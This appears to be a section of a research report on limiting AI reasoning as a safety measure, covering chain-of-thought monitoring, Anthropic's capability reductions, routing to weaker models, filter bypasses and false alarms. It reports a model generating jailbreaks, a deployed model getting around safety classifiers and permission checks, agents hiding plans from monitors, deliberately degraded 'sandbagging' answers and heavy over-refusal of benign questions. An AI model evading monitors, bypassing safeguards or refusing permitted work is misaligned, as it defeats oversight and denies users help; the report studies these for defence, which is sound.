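The following numbers are invented to show how much depends on the type of harm. Suppose that switching off reasoning raises the share of harmful requests a model complies with from 5% to 10%.

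| Request | Reasoning | Complies | Output works if it complies | Successes per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long network attack | On | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| Long network attack | Off | 10% | 2% | 2 |
| Short threatening message | On | 5% | 90% | 45 |
| Short threatening message | Off | 10% | 85% | 85 |

Disabling reasoning prevents nine out of ten network attacks, even though the model becomes more compliant. It nearly doubles the number of threatening messages, because the model is more willing to write them and doing so takes almost no reasoning.

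Few studies measure how well harmful output works, although this matters most to anyone disabling reasoning as a safety control. DeepSeek warns in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's dangerous plans more practical to carry out, but reports no measurement of this effect. Some automatic graders, including the StrongREJECT grader that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, consider how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and judging whether a 30-step plan would succeed requires an expert or a realistic simulation.

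One experiment, in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, did test a harmful skill by giving R1 four sample jailbreaks and having it write new ones for other harmful requests. Its rewritten prompts raised the share of harmful answers from 13.5% to 76.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.5% to 73.0% for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers did not have V3 write jailbreaks for comparison, so the contribution of R1's reasoning is unknown. Repeating the test with thinking on and off would take little work and give some evidence of how reasoning affects this ability.

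### What monitors lose

Switching off thinking also removes text that a developer could have checked. Zhao and colleagues' data give an idea of how useful that text is. They judged the thoughts and the answers separately when two models faced jailbreaks:

| Thought and answer | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 63.3% | 83.9% |
| Unsafe thought, safe answer | 17.1% | 7.6% |
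| Safe thought, unsafe answer | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Both safe | 11.2% | 3.1% |

From these figures, a monitor that classified the thoughts perfectly would have caught 88% of the first model's unsafe answers and 94% of the second's before either model wrote them. It would also have blocked 60% of the first model's safe answers, because they followed an unsafe thought. A developer could use unsafe thoughts to trigger a closer check instead of an automatic block.

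With reasoning off, a monitor can read only the answer and, for an agent, its actions and notes. In Tessera and colleagues' game, Gemini also recorded a plan in its scratchpad or messages on 88.8% of the steps where its reasoning contained one. Gemma did so on 60.3%, so a monitor that read everything except the chain of thought would have missed the plan on about two in five of those steps. These agents were cooperative and had no reason to hide anything, and a scheming agent would presumably write down less.

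This loss matters less if the limiter also removes silent reasoning, which monitors cannot read, because the model then has fewer plans that monitors would miss.

Developers who rely on a model's chain of thought have to be careful about how they train the model, because penalising it for what it writes there could teach it to leave out incriminating reasoning while still following the same plan. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought.

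Developers also have to decide who can read a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that if an attacker can see the intermediate steps, more reasoning makes a model less robust, because a longer chain has more places where forbidden content can appear. A company that hosts its own model can show the chain of thought to its monitors and hide it from users. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning, but the developer's monitors have no access to it.

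## How deployed models have had capabilities limited

Companies have tried to weaken a model in one dangerous subject, sent risky requests to a less capable model, or let customers choose how much reasoning a model does. None appears to have announced that it removed reasoning from a deployed model by ablation, steering or unlearning as a safety measure. Anthropic came closest in technique in June 2026, when it said it would use methods such as steering to make one model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, but it dropped the plan within two days.

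### Weakening one skill during training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, shortly after restricting a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at cyberattacks. The company said that while training Opus 4.7 it had experimented with weakening the model's cyber capabilities and leaving the rest alone. The journalist Rory Bathgate could not remember another developer deliberately weakening a frontier model (*‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*).

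Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills did not stop the model from getting better at programming. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, it scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, compared with 53.4% for its predecessor and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. It might have scored higher without the reduction, but only Anthropic could train a version to test this. Opus 4.7 is worse at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview, but that might be because it is a weaker model in general. Neither news report describes the technique or how much cyber skill it removed, and the word "experimented" does not indicate whether it worked.

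Alongside the capability reduction, Anthropic added filters that block requests suggesting high-risk cyber use, and invited security professionals to apply for exemptions.

### A model without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The model still became much better at them. The table compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, all with safeguards switched off.

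| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

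In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets open-source software whose known flaws have all been fixed, and it must find a new flaw and begin turning it into an attack. In the Firefox test, it gets a set of known crashes and must build a working attack from one of them. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

The gap also nearly disappeared on a long attack. Opus 5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in 8 of 10 attempts. Bathgate reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI now rates Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview as similarly capable on this task. On a newer simulation with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. None of these networks had defenders who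 responded to the attack.

Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvements in capability. If that is right, a developer can't keep a model weak at cyberattacks just by leaving them out of its training. The chess experiments support the same conclusion, because models easily learned a skill that had been left out of their training. Both results are reasons to limit general reasoning rather than one subject at a time. However, the same improvements made Opus 5 better at the programming work that customers pay for, so limiting general reasoning would make it worse at that work too.

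However, the scores don't show that reasoning was responsible. A model that never trained on cybersecurity tasks may still have learned a lot about security from other text, and ordinary debugging teaches it to look for the mistakes attackers exploit. Opus 5 also improved at using tools and keeping long tasks on track.

Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits is just as hard to explain. It scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, too close to tell apart, yet Mythos 5 wrote working Firefox exploits far more often. Exploit development may need specialised practice or knowledge that Mythos 5 has and Opus 5 lacks, or the index may miss some general ability that matters for it.

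Anthropic's figures compare finished products that differ in many ways. A controlled comparison would start from one partly trained model and finish its training twice with the same amount of computation, once with cybersecurity tasks and once with other programming tasks. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the developer would then have to test both versions with thinking on and off.

Although Opus 5 lacked cyber training, it sometimes performed nearly as well as Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it nearly the same filters as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The one exception is that every user can look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps programmers secure their own software. The filters still block users from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. A reasoning limiter could hardly block one task without the other, since both require similar reasoning.

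### Routing requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations, while Fable 5, which had additional filters, was available to anyone. According to the models' system card (Anthropic, 2026), classifiers flag attempts to copy the model through its outputs, as well as requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of advanced AI. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and the user was notified. The API blocked flagged requests by default, but customers could choose to have a weaker model answer them.

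The classifiers for cyber requests work in two stages, according to the Opus 5 system card. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic, and when it flags something, a second language model helps determine whether to block the conversation. The second model takes more compute than the probe, but it has to run only on the small part of the traffic that the probe flags.

Routing limits a flagged user to the capabilities of the weaker model, Opus 4.8, but those are well above zero. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built working Firefox exploits in 22 of 250 trials and solved about a quarter of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* therefore goes too far in saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, a rationale close to that of a reasoning limiter.

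The fallback model's capability may also rise. Anthropic's rule was to send flagged requests to its most recent Opus model, and Opus 5 built about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has strict filters, which a flagged request would have to get past. A developer that relies on routing therefore has to test each new fallback model as part of the safeguard.

### How well the filters hold

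Routing leaves the strong model intact, so any harmful request that the classifiers miss reaches a model with its full abilities. This weakness became a public problem three days after the release. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Access returned on 1 July.

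Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

More systematic attacks mostly failed. Anthropic tested Opus 5's filters by having another AI model attack them, with up to 400 calls per session. The attacking model could see when the filters blocked it, go back to an earlier point and try again, but it very rarely succeeded. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the same filters and completed one harmful task, using prompts written specifically for that task. These results are encouraging for a hosted model and stronger than any reported for a reasoning limiter.

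The filters don't stop someone who has the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. If the limit were built into the model itself, the thief would at least have to do some retraining to remove it.

A model can also work around the software that surrounds it. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, a version from September 2026, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task.

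### False alarms

Anthropic set its classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe. It deliberately blocked some harmless requests this way to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only the harmless requests in that margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its benchmark tasks to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. Most of these switches were presumably false alarms, since the tasks measure useful work. Ordinary users ask fewer hard science questions, so they would see a lower rate of switches. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's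 answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Some users concluded that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. Paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reports that outside testers found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The same post reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

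Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an August update that reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, especially for everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that the company says its safeguards are as strong as before. These percentages are relative reductions, so they do not show how likely a harmless request is to trigger a filter.

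### Who gets the full model now

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are still the same model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has stricter cybersecurity and biology filters, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals and states that the filters on its general models block most cyber work. According to Axios, OpenAI also reserves unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models for vetted users.

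Vetted access would also work for a reasoning limiter, but far more people would have a reason to apply for full reasoning than for help with software exploits, which only some customers need. Almost every programmer, analyst and researcher has work that takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones.

### The silent safeguards

Anthropic originally treated requests about developing advanced language models differently from the other flagged subjects. *10th June 2026*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the company as saying that Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but that safeguards would make its help less effective and users would not be told. The safeguards would alter the prompt, add steering vectors or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

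Researchers have used some of these tools to weaken reasoning, and here Anthropic announced them for a product used by the public. Its aim was narrower: to make answers on one subject less valuable. Anthropic did not specify whether steering would target the model's reasoning, knowledge or effort, and it did not report how much worse the answers became.

Researchers objected strongly, and the policy lasted less than 48 hours, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with requests about biology and cybersecurity. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic had chosen the invisible version to release the model quickly, and now called that the wrong tradeoff.

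Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls the original design deliberately triggered sandbagging. The research group argues that training a model to behave well cannot guarantee its behavior if the company can alter the model while it runs, so companies should also make commitments about those alterations. A user who receives a subtly worse answer may rely on it or blame their own work. This risk applies to any reasoning limiter that leaves the model fluent, because bad reasoning is hard to recognise in a well-written answer. The developer would therefore have to tell users that the model is limited, even though this also tells attackers what to look for.

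### Effort settings and thinking switches

The most widely available controls on reasoning are commercial settings. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 adjusts how long it reasons to suit the prompt, and customers can choose among five effort levels from "low" to "max" but cannot turn reasoning off. They can turn it off for Opus 5 on the API, but it is always on in claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, like Fable 5, has no off setting, while anyone can switch reasoning on or off in some open models, such as Qwen3.

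These settings let customers trade quality against price and speed. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.7 writes more tokens at higher effort, which can raise the cost of a request considerably even at the same price per token. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, an extra 5,000 tokens cost 20 cents. That is a small amount to spend on one difficult legal question, but it comes to $200,000 over a million routine ones.

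API customers choose the reasoning setting themselves, so it does not restrict a customer who wants to cause harm. A provider could lock the setting at its lowest level for unvetted users, but this would not remove all of the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's published results also don't show whether turning thinking off would make Opus 5 safer. For its tests of harmful requests on the API, Anthropic combined the results with thinking on and off into one score. It evidently ran the tests both ways, so publishing separate scores would take little extra work and would let outsiders compare the two directly on a frontier model.

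### Comparison with a reasoning limiter

The table compares these measures on the four requirements that a reasoning limiter has to meet.

| Measure | Selectivity | Depth | Durability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing cyber skill in training (Opus 4.7) | Coding still improved, but the effect on cyber skill is unclear | Unclear | Part of the weights, but fine-tuning might restore the skill | High |
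| No deliberate cyber training (Opus 5) | Much of the cyber skill developed anyway | Weak | Someone with the weights could add the training | High |
| Routing flagged requests (Fable 5) | Limits chosen subjects, with false alarms | The full ability remains behind the filter | Lasts while the company controls the weights and the filter | High outside the flagged subjects |
| Thinking off | Affects every subject | Silent reasoning and steps in the answer remain | Ends when someone changes the setting | Good for simple tasks, poor for difficult ones |

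Routing is the most developed of these measures. Companies chose it because customers keep the strong model for nearly all requests, and because developers can correct a mistake in the filter within days. Correcting a mistake in the weights would require more training and testing.

A reasoning limiter could still be useful in such a system if it were applied to the fallback model. Only flagged requests would go to that model, so its weaker reasoning would affect ordinary users much less than if it replaced the main product. Someone whose harmless biology question triggered the filter would still get a fluent answer, and an attacker would get less help with a long plan than Opus 4.8 could give. The limiter would not help with requests that the classifiers miss, or if someone stole the strong model's weights.
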